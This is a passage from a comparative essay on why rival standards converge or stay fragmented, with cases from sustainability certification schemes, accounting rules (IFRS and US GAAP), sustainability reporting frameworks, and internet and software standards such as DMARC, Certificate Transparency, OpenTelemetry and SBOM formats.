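Fransen and Conzelmann compared electronics and chemicals, which each had a single private sustainability scheme, with forestry and clothing, which each had several. They defined a scheme as a non-governmental organisation that writes rules, monitors compliance and enforces them. This excluded individual companies' codes of conduct and statements of principles that nobody reviews. They called an industry cohesive if one scheme served its multinational companies, or if its national associations all used the same international template. They called it fragmented if a serious rival had emerged, worldwide or in particular countries.

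The study draws on interviews held between 2005 and 2011 with people from schemes, companies and campaign groups in the clothing, electronics and chemical industries, and on reports issued from 1996 to 2013. For forestry, it relies on earlier research. It checks eight explanations from the literature, four about the industry and four about its first scheme. In the table, "yes" means that a condition expected to favour a single scheme was present.

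| Condition | Forestry (fragmented) | Clothing (fragmented) | Electronics (cohesive) | Chemicals (cohesive) | Fits all four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few firms dominate the industry | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bad publicity threatens all firms alike | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Firms make and sell similar things | No | No | No | No | No |
| Checks reveal little of use to competitors | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
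| Campaign groups did not help govern the first scheme | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The first scheme had lenient rules | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The first scheme was international from the start | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Trade associations helped set up the first scheme | No | No | No | Yes | No |

### Big firms, campaigners and strict rules

Industrial concentration matters because a few large firms can agree on a standard among themselves. In 2004, HP, Dell, IBM and other large companies created the Electronics Industry Citizenship Coalition (EICC), now called the Responsible Business Alliance. Its first code resembled HP's own policy for suppliers. Relatively few contractors also did most of the industry's mass manufacturing. Clothing, by contrast, involves thousands of companies, from sports brands to discount retailers, and between 1995 and 2005 they and their critics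 founded eight schemes.

Companies were divided over campaign groups, which some wanted as partners and others distrusted. The World Wildlife Fund and its allies created the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993 and gave companies only a third of the say in its decisions. Forest owners objected to this, and to rules they considered costly and impractical, so they set up their own schemes. In clothing, large Dutch retailers left the Fair Wear Foundation, which included trade unions and activists, and later backed the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), which retailers ran themselves. The EICC avoided such a split by keeping campaigners out. It later offered them an advisory role, which they declined because it gave them too little influence.

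The strictness of the first scheme determined how many firms could accept it. The EICC's code did not require a living wage or refer to the conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, so most firms could sign it, and any that wanted to do more could do so individually. The FSC's stricter rules created demand for a cheaper alternative. An earlier study that Fransen and Conzelmann cite found that companies were much less likely to seek FSC certification if they knew of a competing scheme run by industry.

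Rival standards can also form because critics consider an existing one too weak. Some American campaigners thought the Fair Labor Association (FLA), which Nike and Reebok had joined, was too lax about wages and published too little about its inspections, so they supported a stricter rival, the Worker Rights Consortium.

### One code for chemicals after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak followed a 1976 accident at Seveso, Italy, and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, including companies that had never had an accident. Companies in Canada and the United States responded with a code of conduct called Responsible Care.

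National trade associations ran the code as part of their existing work rather than through a separate organisation, and many of them, especially in the largest industrial countries, made it a condition of membership. Where they did, a company that refused the code had to leave its association, so it could not simply switch to a more lenient scheme. The associations were gatekeepers, and the loss of membership was the penalty p in the adoption formula. An international council has coordinated the national programmes since 1989, and by 2010 the code had spread to 54 associations representing 60 economies.

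Chemical companies faced the penalty mainly for refusing the code, not for performing badly under it. National programmes differ in which substances they cover and how they check companies, and Fransen and Conzelmann cite studies that found oversight was often lacking. The industry therefore agreed almost completely on a standard, but the consequences for failing to meet it were much weaker.

Trade associations explain the outcome in the chemicals industry well, but this explanation doesn't fit all four industries, because electronics companies agreed on one scheme without them.

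### What four cases can establish

Electronics and chemicals had large firms, lenient rules and no campaigners, while all three conditions were missing or weaker in forestry and clothing. We therefore cannot tell from this comparison which condition mattered most, or whether only one mattered. The conditions also affect each other. A few dominant companies can keep campaigners out, whereas campaigners find allies more easily among many divided firms. Once involved, campaigners usually press for strict rules.

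Some matches would also arise by chance. If a coin toss decided whether each condition was present in each industry, any one condition would match all four outcomes one time in 16, and at least one of the eight would do so about 40% of the time. Three would match about 1% of the time if the conditions were independent, but they are not.

The strictness explanation fits clothing only loosely, because several schemes, some strict and some lenient, appeared there at about the same time. Fransen and Conzelmann ran no statistical test and describe their study as a plausibility probe. They also noticed signs that electronics might not stay cohesive. In 2012 Apple asked the FLA, until then a clothing and sportswear scheme, to audit its supplier Foxconn, while remaining a member of the EICC.

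### Two verdicts on forestry

Turcotte and colleagues describe forestry as a case of consolidation, coffee as partly consolidated, and textiles as still fragmented, with more than 20 standards.

The two studies agree on what happened in forestry. After the FSC appeared, industry groups and governments started at least ten national schemes. In 1999 European forest owners founded what is now the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which recognises national schemes under one label. By 2012 it recognised schemes in 30 countries, including the main industry schemes in the United States and Canada. If the bakery's cardboard cake boxes are made with wood from a certified forest, they will probably carry the FSC's label or the PEFC's.

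| Definition of convergence | Did forestry converge? |
|---|---|
| One scheme replaces all the others | No, the FSC and the PEFC both survived |
| The number of rival schemes falls | Yes, from a dozen or so to two main ones |
| The rules of the remaining schemes become more alike | Yes, to a considerable extent |

Forestry is still fragmented by the stricter test of convergence, which requires a single scheme, since neither organisation shows signs of giving way. The drop in the number of schemes still matters to timber buyers, who now have to understand two labels instead of a dozen.

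The rules grew closer partly because campaigners publicised the differences. In 1999 the American retailer Home Depot commissioned an independent study to test the claim that the industry's Sustainable Forestry Initiative was equivalent to the FSC. The study found the FSC superior, and the industry scheme then substantially revised its rules. Competition between standards can strengthen the weaker one, at least when someone compares them in public and large customers take notice.

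Large customers also helped both labels survive. Britain's government, for example, accepted either FSC or PEFC certificates for the timber it bought, so suppliers had no reason to abandon the PEFC. Certified forest grew from 1 million hectares in 1996 to 360 million in 2010, about 9% of the world's forests. North America and Europe had 91% of the certified area, although the FSC's founders had mainly been concerned with tropical forests.

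### Who pays for several standards

Turcotte and colleagues propose that the number of standards falls when powerful companies bear the cost of having several. In forestry, large logging firms had to comply with the different schemes, and national schemes united under the PEFC. In clothing, brands and retailers could pass the cost to suppliers. A factory making aprons for three retailers might face three codes and three sets of inspections, but it could not make the retailers agree on one.

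Coffee lies between the two. Small growers bore most of the costs, but the organisations behind the standards had some sympathy for them. In 2011 Fairtrade, UTZ Certified and the Rainforest Alliance declared a shared goal, and they developed joint training and audits. 4C, a business-led standard that began as a competitor, became an entry level from which growers could move to stricter certification, replacing some of the rivalry with layering. Rainforest Alliance and UTZ merged in 2018, but Fair Trade USA had left the international Fairtrade organisation in 2011 because it wanted to certify coffee plantations as well as cooperatives.

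The explanation based on who pays fits these three industries, though the fit could as easily be due to chance as the findings on four industries. Unlike the adoption formula, it accounts for cases where the firm that chooses the standard does not pay the cost c.

### Why clothing codes stayed apart

*Why do private governance organizations not converge?* (Fransen, 2011) reports that convergence among labour-standards schemes in the clothing industry was "virtually absent". The number of schemes had risen from five to seven since researchers first predicted convergence. The schemes had not agreed on common labour standards, publishing factory audits, or recognising each other's checks.

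Fransen's explanation is political. The companies were divided among themselves, and so were the campaign groups. The schemes govern an unequal relationship between workers and business, so supporters care as much about who controls a scheme as about whether its methods work. Organisations also benefit from the roles their own schemes give them. Many schemes began as protests against another scheme, so their supporters continued to attack each other in public.

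The fate of an attempt to bring them together shows how these obstacles worked. In 2004 five schemes and the Clean Clothes Campaign, an activist network, started the Joint Initiative on Corporate Accountability and Workers' Rights. Fransen (2010), in *Minding their own business?*, describes what followed:

1. The organisers left out the schemes that businesses controlled, so the group would represent only "credible" approaches.
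2. After almost a year, the members agreed on a common labour standard that included a living wage. They adopted it only for a pilot project, and the FLA in particular made no commitment to use it afterwards.
3. They planned to try out their methods in Turkish factories. Some members expected the trial to show which method worked best, but by the end of 2006 the group had dropped the comparison.
4. During the same period BSCI, one of the excluded schemes, struck a deal with Social Accountability International (SAI), a member of the group. BSCI changed the living wage from an aspiration to a requirement, and could now cite a standard that campaigners had helped to write. An international textile union and a labour-rights network left SAI's board in response.

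By then the schemes had formed two loose blocs. Their written rules were becoming stricter as more companies adopted codes based on ILO conventions, but businesses were gaining control over inspections. Workers' representatives were losing influence over enforcement, even though a count of the differences between the codes would have suggested progress.

Sharing inspection results further reduced the need for a common code. In 2004 a British consultancy presented Sedex, a database through which a supplier could show one audit to several customers. About three years later it held information on more than 6,000 suppliers. Like a converter between formats, it saved money while letting each customer keep its own code. It also kept the results from campaigners.

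Fransen also argues that merging became harder over time. When the first schemes started in the mid-1990s, their founders were still working out what they wanted. A decade later the schemes had staff, members and settled positions, and each could easily calculate what it would lose by merging. The leaders of OpenTracing and OpenCensus, by contrast, agreed to close both projects while tracing was still new to most companies.

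Even the bodies that coordinate standards have multiplied. Fransen (2015), in *The politics of meta-governance in transnational private sustainability governance*, studied agriculture, where several groups had tried to coordinate competing schemes. The best known is the ISEAL Alliance, an association of standards organisations. Coalitions with different ideas about sustainable farming had set up rival coordinators, so the coordinators competed with one another just as the schemes did.

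Backer (2011), in *Luc Fransen*, a commentary on the 2011 article, questions whether convergence should be the goal. On this view, schemes are like competing products, and making them all disclose how they work may be more useful than merging them. Forestry partly supports this, because public comparison helped raise the weaker rules. The view is less convincing for clothing, where Sedex kept audit results private and suppliers, not the companies choosing the schemes, bore much of the cost.

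### Accounting rules that partly converged

Company accounts differ from voluntary codes because securities regulators can reject a listed company's report. In the United States, domestic listed companies follow generally accepted accounting principles (US GAAP). The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body, writes these rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces them. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), also private, writes International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which the European Union and many other jurisdictions use.

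Suppose the bakery grows into a listed chain. It buys 100 sacks of flour at $20 each, then 100 more at $30, and uses 100 during the year. Under US GAAP, it may assume it used the newest sacks first, at a cost of $3,000. IFRS prohibits that assumption. If the chain instead assumes it used the oldest first, the cost is $2,000 and its profit is $1,000 higher, even though its purchases and sales are the same.

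At a meeting in Norwalk, Connecticut, in September 2002, FASB and the IASB promised their best efforts to make their accounting standards fully compatible, according to an editorial in World Accounting Report. The boards aimed for standards that matched "in principle if not in words", as the Journal of Accountancy put it. In the same year, the EU made IFRS compulsory for listed groups from 2005.

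A separate negotiation concerned the US requirement that listed foreign companies show what their profit and equity would have been under US GAAP. The European Commission considered imposing a similar requirement on companies in Europe that did not use IFRS. According to *Relations with the US*, the Commission and the SEC agreed on a road map towards treating IFRS and US GAAP as equivalent, and in 2006 the accounting boards set milestones for it. In November 2007, the SEC dropped its requirement for companies using IFRS.

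The SEC then considered moving American companies to IFRS. It proposed a road map in 2008 and planned to vote in 2011 on a requirement that could have started in 2015, but *Convergence of U.S. GAAP and IFRS*, an accounting firm's summary, records that it postponed the decision. InsuranceNewsNet's *The Rise and Stall the U.S. GAAP and IFRS Convergence Movement* reports that Mary Schapiro, who chaired the commission, said in 2012 that she felt no pressure "to go along with anybody". The SEC's staff published a final report that July without making a recommendation, and the commission never held the vote.

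The staff report gives several reasons why a switch was difficult. Most commenters wanted FASB to keep a role in approving international standards. Other regulators relied on US GAAP, and a switch might have required new federal and state laws. Under one compromise, FASB would have reviewed each new international standard and endorsed it for American use.

The boards also found it much easier to agree on some subjects than others. CFO reported that in 2011 an SEC official said the boards were making good progress on revenue and leases but struggling to agree on financial instruments, especially hedging. They issued nearly identical revenue standards in 2014. Their 2016 lease standards both put most leases on the balance sheet but spread the expense differently over time, and they never agreed on one way to calculate expected losses on loans.

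The SEC's decision to accept IFRS accounts from foreign companies without conversion to US rules may have weakened the case for merging the two standards. Those companies no longer had to pay for a second calculation, so they had less reason to press for a single set of rules. American companies already had a complete system that their accountants, lenders and courts knew. Switching would have cost them a great deal, and most of the benefit would have gone to investors comparing companies across borders.

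FASB (2020) counted more than 100 countries outside the EU that required or permitted IFRS, or a local variant, as of 2013. American domestic companies still use US GAAP. FASB continues to cooperate with other standard-setters. *FASB, ASBJ to advance accounting standard-setting cooperation* (Umesh, 2026) reports that FASB and Japan's accounting board held their 36th meeting in August 2026.

### Sustainability frameworks under one foundation

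Sustainability reports cover topics such as a company's emissions, water use and treatment of workers. By 2020 companies could choose among several voluntary frameworks for these reports, and large companies often used more than one. Most of the frameworks written for investors later came under the IFRS Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the IASB.

| Framework or body | Started | What it provided | What happened to it |
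|---|---|---|---|
| Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) | 1997 | Standards on a company's effects on the world | Remains independent |
| Climate Disclosure Standards Board | 2007 | A framework for climate information in annual reports | Joined the IFRS Foundation in January 2022 |
| International Integrated Reporting Council | 2010 | Principles for combining financial and other information | Merged with SASB in June 2021 |
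| Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) | 2011 | Measures for each industry | The merged body joined the IFRS Foundation in August 2022 |
| Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures | 2015 | Recommendations on climate risk | Disbanded in October 2023 after its work passed to the IFRS Foundation |

The foundation's trustees announced a new body, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), at the UN climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021. The ISSB issued its first two standards in June 2023, one on sustainability in general and one on climate. It kept SASB's industry measures as guidance and built its climate standard on the task force's recommendations, so companies that had used either could reuse much of their earlier work.

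The EU had already proposed its own law in April 2021. The European Parliament and the governments of the member states adopted it in December 2022, and the European Commission adopted the first European Sustainability Reporting Standards, drafted by the advisory body EFRAG, in July 2023.

The EU standards require companies to report some harms that the ISSB's do not. Suppose a drought raises the price of the bakery chain's wheat, and the chain's factory pollutes a river at no cost to the chain. Under ISSB standards, the chain must report the drought if it could affect the company's finances, but it need not report the pollution. Under the EU standards, it must also report significant harm to people and the environment, even if the harm costs it nothing.

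Both systems were still changing in 2026. Early in the year, the EU narrowed its requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in turnover. In July the Commission adopted simpler standards, along with a voluntary one for smaller companies (EUbusiness' *Revised sustainability reporting standards to reduce red tape for EU businesses* (2026)). XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law* reported that the simpler standards later took legal effect. On 3 December, Business Quarter's *Europe reconsiders overseas sustainability reporting requirements* (2026) reported that EFRAG was reconsidering what companies based outside the EU should have to disclose.

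TriplePundit's *Support for Global Sustainability Reporting Standards is Growing* (2026) described the ISSB as "slowly gaining ground" as a global baseline. Asia Pacific led the adoption of sustainability standards, according to research by the accountancy body ACCA, reported in October in *Asia Pacific leads adoption of sustainability reporting standards, finds ACCA* (Umesh, 2026). Canadian companies were slowly settling on fewer frameworks, according to Sustainability Online's *Canadian firms are consolidating sustainability reporting, says ISF* (2026). The United States had no comparable federal requirement. The SEC adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024 but stopped defending it in court a year later.

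Companies' own reports have converged less than the list of mergers suggests. *Onset of Mandatory Sustainability Requirements Begins to Impact Global Reporting* (O'Bannon, 2026) describes a June 2026 study by three accountancy organisations, which found that global companies still used a patchwork of standards. *Global sustainability reporting edges towards uniform standards, study finds* (Umesh, 2026), published the next day, covers research that found many large companies moving towards ISSB or EU standards. If that continues, there will probably be two main systems instead of one, much as in forestry.

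### Why private frameworks merged and governments kept their own

The private frameworks had more to gain than to lose by merging. None of them could compel companies to report, so each depended on wide voluntary use. Investors and companies complained about the number of frameworks, and the IFRS Foundation had a long-standing relationship with securities regulators, which none of the frameworks had. The SASB and its partners also all wrote for investors, so they could combine their work without giving up its purpose. GRI's standards address a company's effects on everyone else, so it had more to lose from joining a body that writes for investors. It cooperates with the ISSB but has not merged with it.

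A government can legally require companies to use its standard, so it gains less from adopting one with more users. Adopting a shared standard would also mean giving up control over rules for which its voters and courts hold it responsible. The EU wanted reports that would support its environmental policies, and the ISSB's focus on investors did not meet that need.

Governments do sometimes adopt outside rules, though. In accounting, the EU adopted standards from a private board in 2002, when its member states had no common set for listed groups, and it kept the power to approve each standard before it became binding. The United States already had a complete set and kept it. In sustainability reporting, the EU had begun work on its own rules before the ISSB existed, while many countries adopting the ISSB's standards had no comparable system to replace. Whether a government already had rules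 or was developing them seems to explain these choices better than any general preference for national or international rules.

Mapping one standard's requirements to another's has reduced the work of keeping two systems. In May 2024 the IFRS Foundation and EFRAG published guidance that matches their climate requirements, so a company subject to both can prepare much of the information once. The guidance is less help to a company moving from ISSB-only reporting to the EU standards, because it may never have collected the facts needed for the EU's disclosures about harm to other people.

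## Which predictors hold across the cases

Mapping one standard to another has helped several rivals coexist, including the EU's and the ISSB's sustainability rules, but ease of conversion is only one of the seven candidate predictors from the first section. A good predictor should be present where rival standards converged and absent where they stayed apart, or the reverse.

### How the cases are coded

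Logging and the older industries each had several rivalries that ended differently, so the comparison uses one from each, OpenTracing against OpenCensus in logging and the FSC against the PEFC in forestry. The other rivalries serve as checks on the result.

The rules for the three outcomes are:

- Format is "one" if a single specification does the job in late 2026, "two" if rivals do the same job, and "layers" if people mainly combine formats that do different jobs.
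- Use is "high" if more than nine in ten of those who could keep the records do so, and "medium" if between one and nine in ten do. It is "low" below that, or if the people meant to check the records seldom do.
- Consequence is "automatic" if software refuses nearly every missing or invalid record, "partial" if only some receivers, buyers or regulators impose a penalty, and "none" if nobody does.

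The predictors describe conditions while the rivals were still competing, unless a code says otherwise.

| Predictor | What "yes" means | Other codes |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | A gatekeeper refused people who lacked one particular format | "Later" if this began after the field had one format; "either" if large buyers accepted both rivals |
| Early gain | The first adopter gained before anyone else joined | "Partly" if some others had to join first |
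| Open | Anyone could use every rival freely, and no single party or camp controlled any of them | "Partly" if only some of this was true |
| Easy start | The first version was cheap and allowed weak settings | "Partly" if only one of these was true |
| Split interests | The authors wanted the records for different purposes | "Partly" if they shared a purpose but had their own designs or users to protect |
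| Conversion | Not used | "Two-way", "one-way" or "none" |
| Law | A law or government order named the format | "Later", as above; "some" if only certain countries did |

| Case | Format | Use | Consequence | Gatekeeper | Early gain | Open | Easy start | Split interests | Conversion | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPF and Sender ID | One | Medium | Partial | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | One-way | No |
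| DKIM and DMARC | One | Medium | Partial | Later | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | One-way | Later |
| Certificate Transparency | One | High | Automatic | Later | No | Partly | Partly | No | One-way | No |
| OpenTracing and OpenCensus | One | Medium | None | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | One-way | No |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | Two | Low | Partial | Either | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two-way | No |
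| Content credentials and watermarks | Layers | Low | Partial | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | None | Some |
| FSC and PEFC | Two | Low | Partial | Either | Partly | No | No | Yes | Two-way | No |

Several cells are open to dispute. Many organisations produce SBOMs, and their use is coded "low" only because few customers seem to read them. The forestry figure, 9% of the world's forests, dates from 2010. No tool converts an FSC certificate into a PEFC one, but a buyer who accepts either has the same effect on the seller as such a tool would, so the code is "two-way".

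### The predictors one at a time

**Gatekeepers** did not choose the format in any of the four cases that ended with a single format. Chrome first required logging about 18 months after the IETF published Certificate Transparency, and the US directive on DMARC came more than five years after that specification appeared. The contrast between the US directive and Chile's voluntary advice suggests that gatekeepers had much more effect on use. Tracing fits this pattern poorly because it reached medium use without a gatekeeper. Gatekeepers can also keep a field on one format once it has converged. Fransen and Conzelmann credit the chemical associations, which made their code a condition of membership, with preventing global competitors to it.

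**Early gain** does not predict which formats converged, because it was present for both tracing, which converged, and SBOMs, which did not. It helps explain voluntary use, since firms trace their own software to find faults in it. But Certificate Transparency reached the highest use of all, although certificate authorities gained almost nothing from logging. With SBOMs, developers gain by tracking their own components, but this gives customers no reason to read the files they receive.

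**Open licences** were common to DKIM, tracing and both SBOM formats, so they do not predict convergence either. A restrictive licence can damage one rival, as it did Sender ID, but when both rivals are open, licensing gives users no reason to switch. SynthID has spread among AI companies despite being closed.

A lenient first standard preceded convergence in email but fragmentation in SBOMs, which weakens the finding from the four industries that such a standard leads to a single scheme. Leniency is more clearly linked to whether violations have consequences. Many domain owners who adopt DMARC stop at `none`, which asks receivers to take no action on mail that fails the check. Chrome avoided a similar outcome by tightening its own lenient first rule.

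**Split interests** nearly separate the cases that fragmented from those that converged. The rival groups wanted different things in both fragmented cases, and had milder differences or none in three of the four that converged. SPF and Sender ID are the exception, because their supporters never agreed and the field still ended with one format. Standards can converge because rivals merge or because one wins, and split interests obstruct only mergers. Split interests are also hard to measure fairly, since the best evidence of them is often the failure to agree.

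**Conversion** matches all six cases that ended with one or two formats. It was two-way where both formats survived and one-way where only one did. Two of the one-way conversions have an obvious connection with convergence because they helped people move to the successor. DomainKeys records worked with DKIM, and bridges carried old tracing data into OpenTelemetry. The connection isn't obvious for Sender ID, which read the records of SPF, the eventual winner, or for new static certificate logs, which a proxy can present in the older form. The forestry match also depends on buyers accepting both labels. The "either" code for gatekeepers records the same fact, so the table counts it twice.

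**Laws** rarely named a format, and in accounting their effect depended on where they applied. The EU made IFRS compulsory for its listed groups while American regulators kept US GAAP, so each territory had a single standard but the world still had two. China's labelling rule for AI media similarly sets a standard for one territory.

Different predictors therefore matter for format, use and consequences. The best candidates for predicting whether formats converge are whether the people writing the standards want the same thing and whether conversion between formats leads users towards one standard. For a standard to be used, a field needs either a gatekeeper or enough private gain for adopters. Imposing consequences requires a gatekeeper that can refuse people without losing too much itself, and only browser makers imposed them automatically.

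### How much seven cases can support

If each cell had been filled with yes or no by a coin toss, any one predictor would have had a 1 in 64 chance of matching all six clear format outcomes in the expected direction. The chance that at least one of the seven predictors would do so is about 10%, or about 20% if a match in either direction counts. The three-way codes were chosen with the outcomes already known, which raises the chance further by an unknown amount.

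The sample is also biased towards well-known fields, because people write histories of rivalries that had many users or caused a public argument, while standards that failed quietly leave few records. The cases are also not independent. Google helped shape DMARC, Certificate Transparency, OpenTelemetry and content credentials, so part of what looks like the effect of gatekeepers may be the influence of one company.

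The predictors also influence one another. Gmail probably chose a lenient rule because it receives mail from everyone, and buyers may accept two formats because conversion is easy. Some outcomes are also recent. The first full version of the content-credential specification is less than five years old, too young to count as a failure by Thaler and Aboba's test.

Comparing two similar cases avoids some of these problems, because it holds more conditions constant.

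### Two mergers of email standards

The Sender ID and DKIM mergers took place within about a year of each other. Each combined two designs for authenticating mail and involved patents, and both groups brought their work to the IETF. Their licences differed, but that cannot fully explain why Sender ID failed, because Microsoft's later promise not to sue did not revive it.

The parties also bargained in different places. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) models committees that decide by consensus and tests the model on the IETF. It links a slowdown in the IETF's output of standards between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts over who would gain, which grew as the Internet became commercial. Yahoo and Cisco had settled their conflicts before the DKIM working group started, unlike the parties in MARID. Even so, the IETF took almost two years from the companies' announcement to publish the standard.

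Simcoe's data end the year before MARID began, and they measure how fast groups work, not whether they eventually succeed. Some delay is also worthwhile because members who keep looking may find a better design. His result fits the argument for settling commercial differences first, but it cannot show that another six months would have saved Sender ID.

How much each standard offered receivers that already checked SPF probably mattered more than either the licence or the committee. Thaler and Aboba advise that a new protocol should bring a clear net gain to every organisation that has to change something. Sender ID offered these receivers little, so it had to replace SPF or duplicate it. DKIM added a different kind of evidence and could therefore spread beside SPF.

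### Certificates expire, photographs do not

Certificate Transparency and content credentials both use signatures, hashes and lists of trusted parties. Browsers reject public certificates that lack log timestamps, but social platforms accept photographs without credentials and often remove credentials from photographs that have them.

Ozment and Schechter help explain this with a graph of the decision to authenticate incoming messages. A recipient who does so bears a fixed cost of adopting the system and loses contact with everyone who has not adopted it. That loss shrinks as more people join, so refusing unauthenticated messages becomes worthwhile only beyond a certain level of adoption.

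Suppose a platform receives 1,000 genuine photographs and 50 fakes a day, and none of the fakes has a valid credential. The platform values blocking one fake as much as accepting 10 genuine photographs, so blocking all 50 is worth as much as accepting 500 genuine ones. If 10% of genuine photographs have credentials, refusing everything without one would turn away 900 genuine photographs, so the platform should not do it. The gain and loss are equal when half of the genuine photographs have credentials.

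Chrome could impose its requirement with much less disruption. A few dozen certificate authorities could make almost all new certificates compliant, and Chrome applied its general rule only to certificates issued after a set date, so older ones kept working until they expired. A platform could not use a cutoff date this way for photographs, because people go on sharing old pictures for decades and a camera cannot sign them after they are taken.

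Knowing who ought to have a record also helps. The remote-login program SSH keeps track of whether a server authenticated itself on an earlier visit, so it can detect when the proof later goes missing. DMARC lets a domain owner publish a policy in the DNS, where the receiver can look it up. An unsigned photograph does not reliably identify the camera that took it, so the platform cannot look up whether it should have been signed. Refusing unsigned photographs would therefore be harder, even for a determined gatekeeper, than refusing unlogged certificates was for Chrome.

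Requiring records from one group may not persuade everyone else to produce them. Ozment and Schechter describe how Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS, the secure version of the web's protocol. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 HTTPS certificates and 40 million registered .com names, a ratio of under 1%, although many registered names have no website that would need a certificate. *Measuring HTTPS adoption on the web* (Barnes, King and colleagues, 2017) describes a long campaign to spread HTTPS further through outreach, developer tools and changes to browsers.

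### One tracing project and two ingredient lists

All four projects were open and had corporate support, but OpenTracing and OpenCensus merged while SPDX and CycloneDX did not. The tracing projects had a small installed base in 2019. SPDX had existed for about seven years when CycloneDX started, and the two had different purposes.

The number of formats that one product can support matters too. *Factors that influence the dominance of an enterprise reference architecture* (Rogante, De Vries and Van Wessel) lists conditions from the literature that favour either a single design or several. Easy conversion between designs favours several. So do products that handle more than one design, because their makers have little reason to drop one. Several SBOM generators write both formats. Supporting two tracing interfaces took more work, because each needed its own recording code.

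Buyers were also unlikely to force a choice between SBOM formats. Rogante and colleagues explain this by comparing the formats to memory cards. People choose a camera for its own qualities and accept the card it takes, so rival cards can all keep selling. A company choosing accounting software will probably treat its SBOM format the same way. *Dominant Design or Multiple Designs* (de Vries, de Ruijter and Argam, 2009) studied memory cards and argued that the combination of conditions that let several designs survive would become more common.

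Rogante and colleagues expect several standards to survive when people benefit mainly from others in a small local group. By that item on their list, tracing should have kept several standards, because most of the benefit of a trace stays within one company. Tracing probably converged anyway because the companies share suppliers. The maintainer of a popular library wants to add recording code once, whichever monitoring product each user has bought. SBOM formats face no such pressure, because a generator can write another file without anyone changing the software it describes.

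### Earlier explanations of success

Thaler and Aboba reviewed several Internet protocols and concluded that the most important conditions for early success were a real need and "incremental deployability", meaning that early adopters gain something even if the rest of the Internet doesn't change. When rivals were similar in these respects, open specifications and free code often decided the outcome. IPv4, the Internet's basic addressing protocol, beat Novell's IPX even though IPX was arguably the better design at first, and many attribute this to freely available code.

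In Certificate Transparency, the static log met the second condition but version 2 did not. Thaler and Aboba's focus on need and private benefit explains tracing well. It is less useful for explaining records that mainly benefit outsiders, though they recognise that a government or another body can create incentives.

Ozment and Schechter gave more attention to those incentives. They list six ways to start adoption, and the historical cases include an example of each:

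| Approach | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Require everyone to adopt | Chrome's rule for all new public certificates | Nearly complete use |
| Require some to adopt | The US directive on DMARC | Over 91% of agency domains within 18 months |
| Bundle a useful extra | DMARC's reports to domain owners | About a fifth of the DMARC domains in one scan had no reporting address |
| Spread within one organisation | OpenTelemetry inside a company | 11% to 41% of surveyed organisations use it in production |
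| Coordinate a group | The joint announcement by the two tracing projects | One format |
| Subsidise the cost | US government money for Protobom | A free converter, but still two formats |

The results measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the approaches. In 2006, Ozment and Schechter thought a global mandate was not viable on the Internet because the US government could not impose one abroad. They did not consider that a browser maker might impose one. Chrome could enforce its rule wherever people used the browser, without needing a law.

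Van de Kaa, van den Ende and colleagues (2011), in *Factors for winning interface format battles*, collected 29 factors from 127 publications, including price, financial strength, the installed base and the actions of regulators. Their review supports several patterns in the table. Open licensing generally helps a format, large buyers can influence which format wins, and a standard agreed in committee may still fail in the market. Version 2 of Certificate Transparency and SPF's unused DNS record type are both examples of the last pattern.

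Van de Kaa and colleagues mainly asked which format wins, and less often whether any will. Some of their 29 factors do concern the second question, such as strong network benefits, which make a single winner more likely, and uncertainty, which makes one less likely. But converters, which seem important in several accountability cases, are not listed separately. Also, only 15 of the 127 publications reported quantitative tests, and the study covers standards that let products work together, so its factors do not include the wish to avoid being checked.

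Van de Kaa and de Vries (2015), in *Factors for winning format battles*, applied the 29-factor list to three contests in home networking and sound, and judged it more complete than earlier lists. A longer list can explain more in hindsight, but it can't predict much without weights. Seven cases are too few to estimate 29 weights.

Van de Kaa, de Vries and van den Ende (2015), in *Strategies in network industries*, studied home networking and electronic purses and found that a large and varied group of backers helps a standard if its members are committed to it. C2PA has such a group, but the platforms' handling of content credentials raises doubts about its members' commitment.

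Despite their different methods, these studies largely agree that technical quality seldom decides early success. Van de Kaa and colleagues are a partial exception, having found 39 publications that expected superior technology to help. Publishing a specification is only a first step. All of the studies also give weight to whether the people who have to do the work benefit from it, and many accountability standards are weakest on this point.

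### Whether one standard is better

A field can converge on the wrong standard, though much of the research treats a single standard as success. Fransen and Conzelmann describe researchers as divided on this. Pessimists about competing schemes expect businesses to choose the most lenient one, which leads the others to lower their requirements, and point to the confusion and cost of having several. Optimists expect rivals to raise one another's requirements or to specialise, and worry that a single inclusive scheme will require only what its least willing members accept.

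The optimists can point out that, in that study, both industries with a single scheme began with lenient rules, while rivalry in forestry strengthened the weaker rules. Fransen and Conzelmann cite later research that credits consumers and governments that buy timber with making the two labels more alike in their rules, their certification process and the groups they consult.

The clothing case is evidence for the pessimists. Competition improved the written rules, which outsiders could easily read, much more than the inspections, which they could not see.

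Having several standards also causes confusion, even when none is weaker than the others, as it did with the two tracing projects. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, report a similar problem in AI governance, where firms do not know which frameworks to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. They argue that a new rule that differs from the old ones may improve on them but complicates the field, while one that copies them keeps the field simple but entrenches their mistakes.

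Early agreement can entrench a weak design. Thaler and Aboba give the example of WEP, the first security system for Wi-Fi, which used its encryption method badly. It still spread because it was the only protection available and each network could switch it on alone. The first version of Certificate Transparency proved similarly hard to replace.

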